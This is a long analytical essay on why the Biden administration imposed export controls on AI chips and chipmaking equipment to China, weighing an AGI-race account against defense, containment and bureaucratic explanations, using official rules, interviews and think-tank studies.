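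Chhabra has given a different reason, which supports the defense account. In his 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, he said that when Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, disappeared from public view, China's technology companies stopped resisting demands from the security services. Since then, he argued, it had been safe to assume that the military or the intelligence services would use any commercial technology that helped them. Ma disappeared in late 2020, months after Khan and Flynn had proposed selling to civilian buyers and refusing military ones. If the US government could no longer tell military and civilian buyers apart, it would have had to refuse both, whatever it thought about AGI.

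The timing of the controls is easier to reconcile with the race account. That account predicts controls ahead of a new chip generation, and The Wire China reports that officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could acquire Nvidia's H100, which was about to enter full production. But Pentagon planners who wanted to keep China's military AI behind would have had the same reason to act before the H100 shipped. Senior officials also deliberated until October 2022, although an initial plan was ready by late 2021. They would probably have moved faster if they had believed that every month mattered in a race to AGI.

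### The strategy paper of 2021

The most detailed account of the planning is a Carnegie Endowment study by Christopher Chivvis and Senkai Hsia (2026), who interviewed 33 former Biden officials. They report that the NSC's Technology Directorate set out its approach in an internal strategy paper by the summer of 2021, and that the Principals Committee, the NSC's cabinet-level group, approved it. The government has not published the paper.

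According to the study, the NSC team assumed that AI capabilities would grow exponentially with computing power over time, so a small restriction at "the start of the scaling curve" would have a large effect later. Suppose two countries start with equal compute. One doubles its supply every year, while export controls hold the other to 50 percent annual growth. The first would have a third more compute than the second after one year and more than four times as much after five. Waiting a few years to impose the controls would give up most of that gap.

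Chivvis and Hsia go further and write that, according to Biden officials, technology restrictions would be essential to win the race to AGI. This claim would be the best available evidence for the race account if it were well documented, but their endnotes support it less than their other main claims.

| Claim in the study | What its endnote cites |
|---|---|
| The principals approved a strategy paper by summer 2021 | One anonymous former senior White House official |
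| The team believed that AI capabilities grew exponentially with compute | One anonymous former White House official |
| The Pentagon worried that China's military was catching up | One anonymous former senior White House official |
| The first country to acquire advanced AI, quantum computing or biotechnology would gain disproportionately | Two anonymous former White House officials |
| Biden concluded that the US should not give China technology that could endanger American lives | Two anonymous former White House officials |
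| Restrictions were essential to win the race to AGI | No interview; the title of a White House summary of a Biden–Xi meeting, with a link to a McKinsey explainer on AGI |

The mismatched title and link in the last note look like an editing error, and Chivvis and Hsia may well have heard the claim in an interview. But neither source could show what officials believed in 2021, because the meeting between Biden and Xi took place in November 2022, a month after the rule, and the McKinsey page only explains the term. The sentence should count for little until someone finds a better source.

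The belief about first movers has better support and also strengthens the race account, which covers breakthroughs comparable to AGI. A country has reason to race if the first to acquire a technology gains far more than the second. But the officials believed the same about quantum computing and biotechnology, and they expected economic as well as military gains. They could have held this belief while mainly wanting to stay ahead in weapons or industry.

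Two of Biden's former officials recalled that he thought it common sense not to give China technology that could endanger American lives, which fits the defense account. The policy needed his approval, so his reasons matter at least as much as his staff's, even if they were thinking about AGI.

The endnotes also show that most of what the study reports about the NSC team's thinking comes from just two interviews in Washington, on September 2 and 3, 2025. Chivvis and Hsia warn that they may not have filtered out all of their interviewees' "self-aggrandizements." The Wire China's article is not fully independent confirmation, because the Carnegie Endowment study cites it repeatedly and both drew on former officials of the same administration. Together, the two accounts should count as not much more than one source.

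### What officials remember about AGI

In a January 2025 analysis of the Diffusion Rule, Programmable Mutter, a newsletter on politics and technology, distinguished a bet on scaling from a bet on AGI. The bet on scaling is that more compute makes AI more powerful and that the best models need the best chips. The bet on AGI is that recursive self-improvement will soon turn a short lead into a lasting one. An official who wanted better drones or codebreaking than China would need to accept only the first bet.

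The recollections of 2021 support the first bet better than the second. If McGuire, Chhabra and their colleagues thought compute would determine who had the best AI for intelligence work or the battlefield, they had good reason to restrict it. An AGI race would be another reason for the same policy, but the NSC's assumption about scaling does not require such a race.

WIRED's August 2025 account of the policy's origins drew on more than ten former officials and experts, who remembered different motives. Some recalled concern about AGI, some about specific dangers from AI, and some about research on hypersonic weapons. If AGI had been the agreed aim, participants' memories should be more uniform. Their disagreement fits a coalition whose members supported the same controls for different reasons. But the recollections of concern about AGI also count against the view that it became a motive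 only after ChatGPT, unless they are all mistaken.

Chhabra's testimony is the most useful because he speaks on the record and was at the center of the planning. He said that language models were a big focus in 2022 and that weapons modeling was merely the easiest rationale to understand. He also described a perpetual problem of getting people to think a year or two ahead "when you're on this exponential curve." This closely matches the Carnegie Endowment study's account of the NSC team, but Chhabra appears in the study's acknowledgments, so the two accounts may not be independent.

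But Chhabra did not say whether officials in 2021 or 2022 had given AGI any weight. In an interview for ChinaTalk, Jordan Schneider asked him how much the small probability of radically powerful AI had influenced policymaking in the past. Chhabra answered by describing what Anthropic's coding model could do in 2025 and how cheaply someone could use AI to repeat a famous data breach. Sullivan was similarly general when he told The Wire China in 2025 that frontier AI would bring "strategic, military, and intelligence advantages." He may have had AGI in mind, but a Pentagon official with no interest in it could have said the same.

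These statements all come from 2025, after ChatGPT and the boom that followed. An official who spent a little time on language models in 2021 might easily remember spending much more. Chhabra also has an interest in saying that officials foresaw the importance of language models, because that makes the original policy look wise and supports keeping it. His employer, Anthropic, favors strict controls and expects transformative AI within a few years. His admission about the weapons rationale is more credible, because he was conceding that the government's public case was not its main concern.

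Allen published CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* on October 11, 2022, four days after the rule and several weeks before ChatGPT. He already saw the controls as a policy on AI, so officials did not invent that purpose later. But his view does not show that the policy concerned AGI.

Concern about AGI was much more common in Washington by the end of Biden's term. According to Transformer, key members of the administration grew more worried about it after ChatGPT, when claims such as that AGI was imminent and that its first owner would gain a decisive advantage became popular in policy circles. In January 2025, an anonymous official told the Financial Times that American models were six to 18 months ahead of China's and that "every minute counts," as Programmable Mutter reports. The principals had approved the plan in 2021, so such remarks are poor evidence about it, though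 they are evidence about the later rules.

The race account explains what the NSC's technology staff wanted better than it explains why the rest of the government agreed. The staff wanted to slow China's most advanced AI and believed that the effects of early restrictions would compound, which helps explain why their plan covered AI chips as well as equipment. Some of them were probably thinking about AGI, but no public document from before October 2022 shows that they made it the aim. The president and the Pentagon could support the same plan on ordinary defense grounds, and Commerce and Treasury had doubts about how far it should go.

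### Compute governance and effective altruism

Paul Triolo, a technology analyst, gives a critical history of the same ideas in his Cairo Review essay. He traces the controls to two sources. The first is compute governance, the proposal that governments should manage AI by controlling the hardware it runs on. The second is Washington's growing interest in chokepoints, the places in a supply chain where one country can cut off another. Triolo follows compute governance from AI safety research, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom's work and a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, to CSET and the Biden White House. In his telling, a general worry about who might misuse advanced AI became a specific worry about China in 2021 and 2022, then merged with the interest in chokepoints.

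Triolo's two sources correspond well to the two halves of the policy, the equipment controls and the ban on AI chips. Interest in chokepoints is enough to explain the equipment controls. Khan and Flynn defended them without appealing to AI safety, and the Trump administration had blocked sales of EUV machines before any of the CSET authors entered the White House. Compute governance is more useful for explaining the chip ban, since it treats compute as something to ration even when the buyer is a civilian company.

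Triolo shows that the ideas were available and that people who knew them later held office, but he does not show that those people acted because of them. He cites no internal document, and he is arguing against a policy he considers dangerous. He also says that the public justification for the controls rests on misunderstandings, because China's leading AI developers are civilian companies with little or no connection to the military. Even if he is right about the companies, officials may have sincerely believed otherwise.

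A stronger version of the argument is that effective altruists steered the policy. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members prioritize preventing catastrophes, including ones caused by AI. Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to the movement and backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was a major donor to CSET. Matheny had researched existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Triolo writes that former CSET officials drove the export controls and heavily influenced Sullivan. Transformer concludes that groups funded by Open Philanthropy, including CSET, appear to have shaped the administration's thinking. Transformer's main funder is the same foundation, since renamed Coefficient Giving, so the outlet had little reason to exaggerate the foundation's influence.

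The funding probably affected who was available to advise Biden. CSET gave several people time to study chip supply chains, and they entered government with proposals when few others had any. But the people a donor pays do not necessarily share its worries. The CSET papers discuss weapons, surveillance and subsidies, and contain little that a conventional China hawk would reject. Concern about catastrophic AI also does not lead naturally to support for a race with China. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic with early funding from prominent effective altruists, warned in 2017 that such a race could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes." Someone who took that warning seriously might have preferred an agreement with Beijing.

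The effective altruists' influence also depended on allies who did not share their outlook. Alan Estevez came from the Pentagon, and Matt Pottinger had campaigned against EUV sales while working for Trump. Both would probably have supported some controls on chipmaking equipment without CSET. It is less clear whether they would have proposed a ban on AI chips in 2022, because CSET and the Commission's staff had worked on that idea longer than anyone else.

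### Did companies sell Washington the race?

Transformer puts more of the responsibility on AI companies, which it accuses of selling Washington the idea of a race with China. Some of its evidence predates the 2022 rule and so could help explain it. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars from the government to compete. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook warned the Senate that restricting American innovation would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the Commission, and other industry insiders sat on it.

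But these companies mostly wanted money, military contracts or lighter regulation, none of which requires a ban on selling chips to China. Much of the other evidence came too late to explain the first controls. In 2024, Amodei published his essay calling for democracies to restrict their rivals' access to chips, and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner warned about a Chinese drive for AGI. Scale AI's newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America "must win the AI war" appeared in January 2025.

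Nvidia, the company with the most to lose, opposed the restrictions. An NSC official told Carnegie Endowment researchers that lobbying by firms such as Nvidia amounted to a "scorched-earth campaign", and the researchers conclude that such pressure slowed the final decision and made the controls more cautious. Silicon Valley did not push Washington toward a single policy, because AI developers may gain when their Chinese rivals can't buy the best chips, while Nvidia loses customers.

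The researchers mention a more plausible route for corporate influence. They report that the NSC consulted leading AI labs informally while it assessed the risks and chose a fairly aggressive set of restrictions. The labs knew more than anyone in government about how their models improved with compute, so officials would have been careless not to ask them, but the labs also had an interest in the answer. The study does not name the labs or report what they told the NSC, so it leaves open whether they recommended the controls or only supplied the forecasts that made the controls seem urgent.

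## The October 2022 rule and the speech that preceded it

The 2021 strategy paper remains secret, so the public record of the policy's aims starts with Jake Sullivan's speech on September 16, 2022, and the rule BIS released on October 7. Sullivan set a goal without giving numbers. The rule contained dozens of technical limits, which are better evidence of purpose than the reasons BIS published with them.

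### "As large of a lead as possible"

Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, told the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, that the most important technologies of the coming decade would be computing (including chips, quantum technology and AI), biotechnology and clean energy. On export controls, he said the United States had followed a "sliding scale" that required it to stay only a couple of generations ahead, but now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in certain foundational technologies. His examples were advanced logic chips, which do calculations, and advanced memory chips, which store data.

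Sullivan called leadership in all three families of technology a national security imperative, but he applied the new goal of the largest possible lead only to technologies that many other technologies depend on. His examples of these did not include AI.

The effects of the old and new goals diverge over time. Suppose a new generation of chips arrives every two years and doubles performance. A rival kept two generations behind always has chips with a quarter of the best chips' performance. If the seller instead sets a fixed limit on the performance of chips the rival may buy, that fraction falls to an eighth after two years and a thirty-second after six.

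Estevez described the aim more modestly in CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022), the transcript of an October event at another Washington think tank. He said the United States was no longer trying to keep two generations ahead and was "now just trying to keep ahead." But when asked whether the chip limits would rise as technology advanced, he said he expected them to stay where they were. Fixed limits would in practice produce the growing lead Sullivan had described, because American chips would keep improving while the chips China could buy would not.

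Sullivan gave both an economic and a military reason, saying that computing was a new source of growth and was also driving military modernization. The first reason fits the containment account, and the second fits the defense account. But most of what he said about growth concerned investment at home, and a government can want its own economy to grow without wanting to stunt another's. He was harsher about Russia, saying that year's controls on it had shown that export controls could be a "strategic asset" for imposing costs on adversaries and, over time, degrading their forces. Gregory Allen wrote in an October 2022 analysis for CSIS that Washington had meant the controls on Russia to cause a recession, while those on China hit a limited set of targets.

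In the speech, Sullivan mentioned AI as one item in a list and described an open-ended competition, not a race to AGI. In an interview after leaving office, The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, he said that as national security adviser he had taken very seriously the possibility that transformative AI would arrive soon. He held the post until January 2025, so he may have formed that view well after the speech.

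### The reasons BIS gave

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) justified the rule by citing China's military modernization, its development of weapons of mass destruction, and its human rights abuses. The bureau wrote that China was using advanced computing to make military planning and logistics faster and more accurate, and to improve autonomous systems for radar, jamming and signals intelligence. It said China was also using supercomputers to help design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and AI to monitor its citizens. The bureau quoted an intelligence assessment that China intended to at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade.

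BIS treated AI as a way of processing large amounts of data. It noted that China wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, but wrote nothing about language models, AGI or an advantage for the first country to develop AGI. It also did not give economic competition as a reason for the rule. It came closest when it wrote that China's ability to make its own advanced chips would be contrary to American national security and foreign policy interests.

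These omissions prove little, since the law limits the reasons BIS can give. The law also helps explain why nuclear weapons figure so heavily in those reasons. BIS wanted to stop American engineers from servicing machines in China's most advanced chip factories, even where the machines were outside US jurisdiction. Its authority over what Americans do abroad covers nuclear devices, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, and foreign military intelligence. To use that authority, BIS had to connect ordinary chip factories to such weapons, so it pointed out that advanced chips can model nuclear explosions and simulate missiles. Chhabra's remark that weapons modeling was the easiest rationale to understand omits that the law also required this rationale for part of the rule.

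Within weeks, the government changed its legal grounds for restricting the A100 and H100. In August it told Nvidia that its order addressed the risk of military use in China and Russia, according to the company's statement in ETCentric's *Nvidia Offers Advanced Chip to Clear U.S. Export Control List*. In October BIS cited "regional stability" as the reason for controlling such chips, and it applied the control to China but not Russia. Officials presumably had the same aim in both months and changed the wording to suit the legal tool.

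The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) came a little closer to the race account in its press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). The main text describes chips "used in military applications." But in a list of earlier actions near the end, BIS called the chips it had restricted that summer "essential for highly capable artificial intelligence applications." Officials who cared only about existing weapons would have had less reason to use that phrase, though it fits military AI as well as AGI.

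### The limit on AI chips

Under the October rule, a chip needed a license for China if it met two conditions. The first was a processing score of at least 4,800. BIS calculated the score by multiplying the number of operations the chip performs each second, in trillions, by their bit length, the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. A chip could reach 4,800 with 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second or 300 trillion 16-bit ones. If a chip worked at several bit lengths, BIS used the highest score. The second condition was that the chip could exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips, not counting transfers to and from its working memory.

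Nvidia's specifications for three of its data-center chips show how the test worked:

| Chip | Trillions of 16-bit operations a second | Score (limit 4,800) | Link speed in gigabytes a second (limit 600) | License needed for general sale to China? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 125 | 2,000 | 300 | No |
| A100 (2020) | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes |
| A800 (2022) | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | No |

The A100 was 4 percent over the first limit and exactly at the second, so BIS almost certainly set both limits with that chip in mind. The H100 was about to replace the A100 as Nvidia's best chip, which would leave the V100, still legal to sell to China, two generations behind. The rule therefore started close to the "n minus 2" approach that Sullivan had just abandoned, but BIS now meant to keep the limits fixed.

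A month after the rule, Lee (2022) reported for Reuters, in *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls*, that Nvidia was offering the A800. The A800 carried data between chips at 400 gigabytes a second, and its other main specifications were the same as the A100's or nearly the same, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports*. Nvidia told Lee that nobody could program the chip to exceed the limit, which mattered because BIS had also covered chips that buyers could reprogram to run faster links.

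An analyst told Lee that the slower links were a clear downgrade for data centers that use thousands of chips together. But slower links delay a training run only when the chips are waiting for one another's results. If a run on A100s spent a fifth of its time waiting, and each exchange took one and a half times as long on A800s, the whole run would take 10 percent longer. Officials who believed that an AGI lead was at stake would hardly have thought this delay was enough. The gap looks like a drafting mistake. The control covered only chips that met both of BIS's conditions, so a designer could escape it by making a chip that failed either one. Nvidia said the A800 had gone into production in its third quarter, so it was making the chip by the end of October at the latest, and had probably designed it from the August notice.

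By including link speed, BIS targeted chips that work together in large numbers. Allen, writing for CSIS, noted that China could still buy powerful chips meant for single machines, such as video game consoles. The race account predicts this choice of targets, but the choice also fits the defense account, which predicts controls on supercomputing.

The scoring formula is more revealing. Scientists who simulate weapons generally need 64-bit numbers, because small rounding errors build up over millions of steps, but developers can train AI models with 16-bit or shorter numbers. In its fastest 64-bit mode, the A100 performs 19.5 trillion operations a second, which gives a score of only 1,248. It needed a license only because BIS gave full credit for the shorter numbers common in AI. The formula's drafters wanted to restrict AI itself, as Chhabra later said, and not just nuclear modeling. But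 the armed forces train their models with the same arithmetic, so we cannot infer from the formula whether the drafters were thinking of AGI or of autonomous weapons.

### Supercomputers and the 28 organizations

BIS wrote a separate control for supercomputers. It defined them as systems able to perform 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations a second, or 200 quadrillion 32-bit ones, within 41,600 cubic feet, the volume of about 400 server racks. Sellers needed a license even for fairly weak chips if they knew the chips would go into a supercomputer in China.

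This control fits the defense account best, because its threshold is set in the high-precision arithmetic used for weapons simulation and it extends the 2015 restrictions on supercomputing centers. It also limited AI to some degree, since about 5,100 A800s, counted in their fastest 64-bit mode, would reach the threshold, and a cluster of that size could train a large language model. Nvidia could sell A800s freely in China, but it needed a license to knowingly supply that many for one such system.

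BIS expected the supercomputer control to add five license applications a year, compared with 1,600 for the new controls on AI chips and computers containing them. The government justified the rule largely by citing supercomputers and weapons, but it expected nearly all of the rule's effect on licensing to come from the AI chip controls.

BIS also stopped foreign factories from using American technology to make chips for 28 Chinese organizations already on the Entity List. The 28 included seven national supercomputing centers, the National University of Defense Technology, and surveillance companies such as SenseTime and Megvii. They did not include Alibaba, Baidu or Tencent, which had the money to train very large models. Allen was surprised that BIS had also left out Cambricon, a leading Chinese designer of AI chips. The selection closely fits the military and human rights reasons, and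 a government using the list to hold back China's AI industry would have chosen differently. However, BIS chose only from organizations it had listed between 2015 and 2021, so the selection also reflects those earlier decisions.

### Chipmaking equipment

The equipment controls applied to Chinese factories making any of three kinds of chip:

- logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometers or below, or with newer three-dimensional transistors;
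- working memory at 18 nanometers or below;
- flash memory, which stores data when the power is off, with 128 or more layers.

SMIC was already mass-producing chips at 14 nanometers. "N minus 2" had let China keep advancing, but under the new rule American companies could no longer supply or service that production line. Writing for CSIS, Allen concluded that Washington was trying to push Chinese chipmaking below its current level, and he described the treatment of large parts of China's technology industry as "strangling with an intent to kill." The flash memory limit also threatened the best factories of YMTC, which Apple had considered as a supplier for iPhones sold in China. BIS said such memory has military uses. But flash memory matters much less than processors for training AI, and the containment account explains its inclusion better than the race account does.

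BIS went further in one provision, restricting American supplies to companies in China that make chipmaking machines or their components, even if the machines are for older chips. Estevez said at CNAS that he wanted to keep China from copying the tools the United States would no longer sell. In November 2022 a member of an industry advisory committee asked whether BIS intended to affect factories that serve older chip production. Kendler (2022), in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, replied that the intent was to restrict domestic Chinese equipment companies, although the text also covered foreign ones.

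Her answer is some of the better evidence for the containment account. She was explaining a technical provision to people who had to comply with it, and she named an entire civilian industry as the target. Supporters of the defense account can reply that a company learns to make advanced tools by making simple ones. That may well be true, but the same reasoning would justify holding back almost any industry that might one day support an army.

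BIS left most older chip production alone. Estevez said he had no problem with China making chips for washing machines and airbags, and pointed out that General Motors had been parking unfinished cars because it lacked such chips. BIS reviewed license applications case by case for foreign-owned chip factories in China, but applied a presumption of denial to Chinese-owned ones. That difference fits an effort to hold back Chinese companies, but it also kept allies such as South Korea on good terms with Washington.

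### Why the ban covered all of China

In an interview with The Wire China, Allen called the shift from restricting particular organizations and military uses to restricting China as a whole "a very big turning point" in the two countries' trade. BIS cited military-civil fusion as the reason for the change. According to Kendler, China had blurred the line between civilian and military buyers so thoroughly that the rule had to apply to every organization above the thresholds, whether or not BIS had listed it.

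One version of this argument is about the chips themselves. CSIS's *Blocking China’s Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security* reports that CSET reviewed 21,088 Chinese military contracts from 2020 and found that every purchase of AI chips specified an American product. Chinese resellers could pass the chips to the military even when the American seller obeyed the law. The defense university, for instance, kept building supercomputers with Intel processors after the 2015 restrictions.

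In the other version, a chip helps the military even if it never leaves a company's data center, because the military can use the model the company trained on it. Allen wrote that Beijing designed military-civil fusion to make the best commercial AI available to the armed forces.

Critics object that most of the affected uses were civilian. CSIS's *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls* reports that American designs accounted for more than 90 percent of the AI chips in Chinese data centers. A national ban therefore affected search engines and shopping sites as well as weapons laboratories. Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment asked Estevez whether BIS had weighed the foreseeable damage to China's economy, which might exceed the damage to its military. Estevez answered that national security would outweigh such concerns, and that the rule affected only the highest end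 of the chip business. Nvidia later told The Wire China that commercial chip sales are no more of a threat than sales of jetliners and pickup trucks, which the United States does not control.

The contracts show that the Chinese military wanted American chips, but not what share of the total it bought. The quantities needed also weaken the first version of the argument. Estevez said in The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work* that smuggling probably can't supply the volume of chips China needs. But a weapons laboratory may need only a few hundred, which it could get from smugglers. A national ban does much more to stop a buyer that needs tens of thousands, such as a company training a leading model. The breadth of the ban therefore makes more sense if officials wanted to slow Chinese AI in general, for military or other reasons.

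The second version justifies that breadth, but it has no obvious limit. Sullivan himself said that Russia had resorted to putting dishwasher chips in military equipment, so old civilian chips can end up in weapons too, yet BIS let China keep making them. Military-civil fusion explains why officials didn't try to separate military from civilian buyers, but to choose these products they must also have judged that advanced computing mattered far more than other civilian technology.

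The ban also depended more on a data center's location than on its owner's nationality. It applied to an American company's data center in China, as CSIS observed, but not to a Chinese company's data center in India. Neither the race account nor the containment account explains this well, because a Chinese lab can train a model just as well on chips abroad, and under a containment policy BIS would restrict Chinese companies wherever they operate. Agency routine is the most likely explanation, since export controls traditionally depend on where goods are going.

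### Why October?

Officials wanted to act before the H100 reached Chinese buyers and while China still had trouble making advanced chips of its own. They also hoped Japan and the Netherlands would join, but those talks moved slowly. In the week after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan that August, almost 200 Chinese planes entered the island's air defense zone, and China fired missiles into the surrounding waters. The former official who denied that the controls were a direct response to these exercises also told The Wire China that steps "well under way became all the more urgent." Nvidia received its notice the same month.

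In the rule, BIS justified skipping prior public comment by citing an "urgent need" to counter China's actions. Estevez described the timing with less urgency at CNAS three weeks later. "The timing just worked out, frankly," he said, explaining that the rule was extremely complex, that it was finally ready, and that the administration wanted to show its allies it would bear some of the cost itself. Acting alone was also less risky than it seemed, because only American companies made the dozen or so tools that BIS had newly listed.

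The date does not favor the race, defense or containment account over the other two. The controls came just before the H100, but they also followed the exercises around Taiwan and a July 2022 report by the analysis firm TechInsights that it had found a 7-nanometer chip made by SMIC, a gain for Chinese industry. The H100 best explains why the government notified Nvidia without waiting for the full rule, but the Principals Committee had approved the underlying strategy a year before any of these events.

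## Disputes between agencies and the follow-up rules, 2022 to January 2025

More than a year passed between the Principals Committee's approval of the chip strategy and the October 2022 rule, and BIS then kept revising the rule until Biden left office. In the momentum account, this pattern is due more to how government works than to any guiding aim. In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Allison (1968) argued that what looks like a nation's choice often results from organizations following their routines or from bargaining among officials with different goals. Where routine dominates, he wrote, a government's behavior tomorrow will differ only marginally from its behavior today.

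If the chip controls resulted from routine, we would expect small steps led by the agency already in charge of exports. If they resulted from bargaining, we would expect delays and compromises.

### The agency split

According to the Carnegie Endowment study, officials agreed that some controls were necessary but disagreed about how far to go and how well the controls would work. The NSC and the Departments of Defense, State and Energy wanted strict limits. The Commerce Department, the US Trade Representative and the Treasury were more cautious, and the Treasury objected most.

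Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen and her deputy, Wally Adeyemo, wanted to keep China dependent on American technology for longer. Treasury officials expected China to catch up whatever Washington did. They thought a ban would give Chinese companies a reason to build their own chip industry, and China might end up about as capable as the United States while no longer needing its products. If Chinese AI ran on American hardware, Washington would have leverage in future negotiations over AI. Treasury officials did not trust Beijing, given its record of intellectual property theft, but they valued economic interdependence more than the NSC did. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo leaned the same way.

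The NSC's supporters replied that President Xi Jinping was already trying to replace American technology. They argued that selling chips would not keep China dependent and would help its military and state hackers build AI models sooner. They also relied on research from CSET and the National Security Commission on AI, which had found that China would struggle to build the necessary chipmaking equipment. The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about how much a ban would speed up China's drive for self-sufficiency and how long that drive would take to succeed.

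Treasury's argument also bears on the race account. Leverage in a future negotiation is worth little if the first country to reach AGI gains a permanent lead. Senior Treasury officials took part in the debate and still preferred to wait, so they probably did not believe that such a breakthrough was close. Biden sided with the NSC, but his reported reason was the danger to American lives.

### Why the plan waited

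According to the Carnegie researchers, this dispute helped delay the plan from late 2021 to October 2022. The Wire China reported that Biden had approved the plan by early 2022. If so, officials spent most of the remaining months deciding where to set the limits, negotiating with allies and drafting the rule. They worked in relative secrecy to keep China from learning the extent of their plans.

The delay gave Chinese buyers more time to purchase technology before it was restricted. When a company later complained that the October 2022 rule had taken effect too quickly, BIS replied that six months' notice would have let Chinese buyers acquire key machines and stockpile parts for supercomputers. The government's deliberations gave those buyers longer than six months, though without the warning that would have prompted them to stockpile. Officials evidently thought that agreement among the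 departments was worth some lost time.

One official told the Carnegie researchers that Beijing's reaction to Pelosi's visit to Taiwan "enabled us to pull the trigger." Bargaining between agencies explains well why a finished plan would wait for a political opportunity.

### The A800, the H800 and the October 2023 rule

Nvidia responded to the first rule with the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with slower links between chips. Officials argued for months in 2023 about what to do. Commerce proposed letting Nvidia sell China a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800, one person told The Wire China, but Defense, State, Energy and the White House rejected the idea. Commerce Secretary Raimondo did favor other tightening measures, including extending the controls to more countries.

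This episode counts against the simplest version of the momentum account, in which an agency keeps extending its own rules. The agency that wrote the chip rules wanted to keep the best-known workaround legal, and other parts of the government overruled it. The dispute also raises the possibility that the gap in the 2022 rule was partly a compromise rather than just a drafting mistake, although nobody involved has said so publicly.

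The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed the gap on October 17, 2023. It explained in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that it had learned of other chips with "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models. BIS dropped the link-speed condition, so any data-center chip with a processing score of 4,800 or more needed a license for China. It also added a measure called performance density, the processing score divided by the chip's area in square millimeters.

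The density measure was meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match a restricted one. Suppose a designer divided an A100, which scores 4,992, into three equal chips. Each would score 1,664, far below the 4,800 threshold, but would have the same density as the original. BIS therefore restricted chips that scored at least 1,600 if their density was 5.92 or higher. The 1,600 threshold applied only to these dense chips, although CSIS describes the change as a cut in the threshold from 4,800 to 1,600.

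BIS also created a lower band for weaker data-center chips. It covered chips with a density below 5.92 that scored at least 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. Sellers could ship these to China under an exception that required them to notify the agency first. The figures below are calculated from Nvidia's specifications and the size of each chip.

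| Chip | Score | Density | Controlled for China under the 2022 rule? | Controlled for China under the 2023 rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Not yet on sale | No |

The main density limit was about 2 percent below the A100's density, just as the original score limit was 4 percent below the A100's score. BIS was still using the A100 as its benchmark a year later, when Nvidia was selling a chip with three times the score, which suggests the agency was trying to preserve the cutoff it had set in 2022. The lower band went further, but it also followed from an older worry. Officials told the Carnegie researchers that they had abandoned "n minus 2" partly because large numbers of older chips would soon match the computing power of advanced ones.

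BIS said the rule would better achieve the objectives of October 2022 and gave no new aim for it, but the agency described the danger differently. In 2022 it had written nothing about language models. Now it warned that "frontier AI models" could help with autonomous combat, target recognition and cyberattacks. BIS may have adopted this concern because ChatGPT had come out in the meantime, or its officials may already have had it, as Chhabra's recollections suggest. The agency based the concern on warfare and did not mention a lead in AGI.

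The rule also extended the license requirement to 43 more countries, by CSIS's count, and to the foreign operations of companies headquartered in China. BIS made these changes because Chinese companies had been buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centers abroad. Under the first rule, a Chinese company had been able to freely buy the chips for a data center in India.

A month before the revision, Huawei embarrassed the US government by releasing the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometer processor made by SMIC. Export controls were supposed to keep Chinese factories well short of that level. Under the momentum account, new rules should follow such embarrassments, and the phone may have strengthened the case for the tighter equipment controls that BIS issued the same day as the revision. But officials had been debating the AI chip threshold for months before the phone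 came out, so the phone can't have prompted them to revise it.

### The chip that BIS left alone

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 1 percent below the new limit of 2,400, and its density was 9 percent below 3.2. In December 2023 Raimondo warned companies that if they redesigned a chip around the limit in a way that let China do AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day." But Nvidia could still sell the H20 in China when the Biden administration left office 13 months later.

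Critics saw the H20 as proof that the whole approach was futile. In *Whack-a-Chip*, Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) examined the code that the Chinese company Tencent had released with its Hunyuan-Large model and reported that Tencent had trained the model on H20s. They called performance thresholds a "whack-a-mole approach" that developers could get around with more efficient software, for instance by storing numbers in fewer bits or activating only part of a model at a time.

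The momentum account predicts that BIS would lower its limit to catch each redesigned chip, but the Biden administration never banned the H20. Its officials told The Wire China that they would have done so eventually, though they had more than a year and issued several other rules in that time. The H20's score was only about 15 percent of the H100's, so they may have considered it weak enough to tolerate for a while, as people with a fixed limit in mind might. The delay is harder to reconcile with the race account, since Tencent had shown that the chip could train a large model.

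### TSMC's chips in Huawei's processors

In October 2024 TSMC told the Commerce Department that one of its chips had turned up in a Huawei AI processor, according to WorldECR's *US orders TSMC to stop shipping advanced chips to Chinese clients* (2024). Within weeks Commerce ordered TSMC by letter to stop supplying Chinese customers with AI chips at 7 nanometers or below. The order took effect on November 11, according to The Star's *US orders TSMC to halt shipments of chips for AI to China* (2024).

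BIS followed its letter with a general rule in January 2025, the same sequence it had used with Intel and Nvidia. Allison argued that organizations respond to new problems with a small set of rehearsed procedures, and this sequence is a good example of one.

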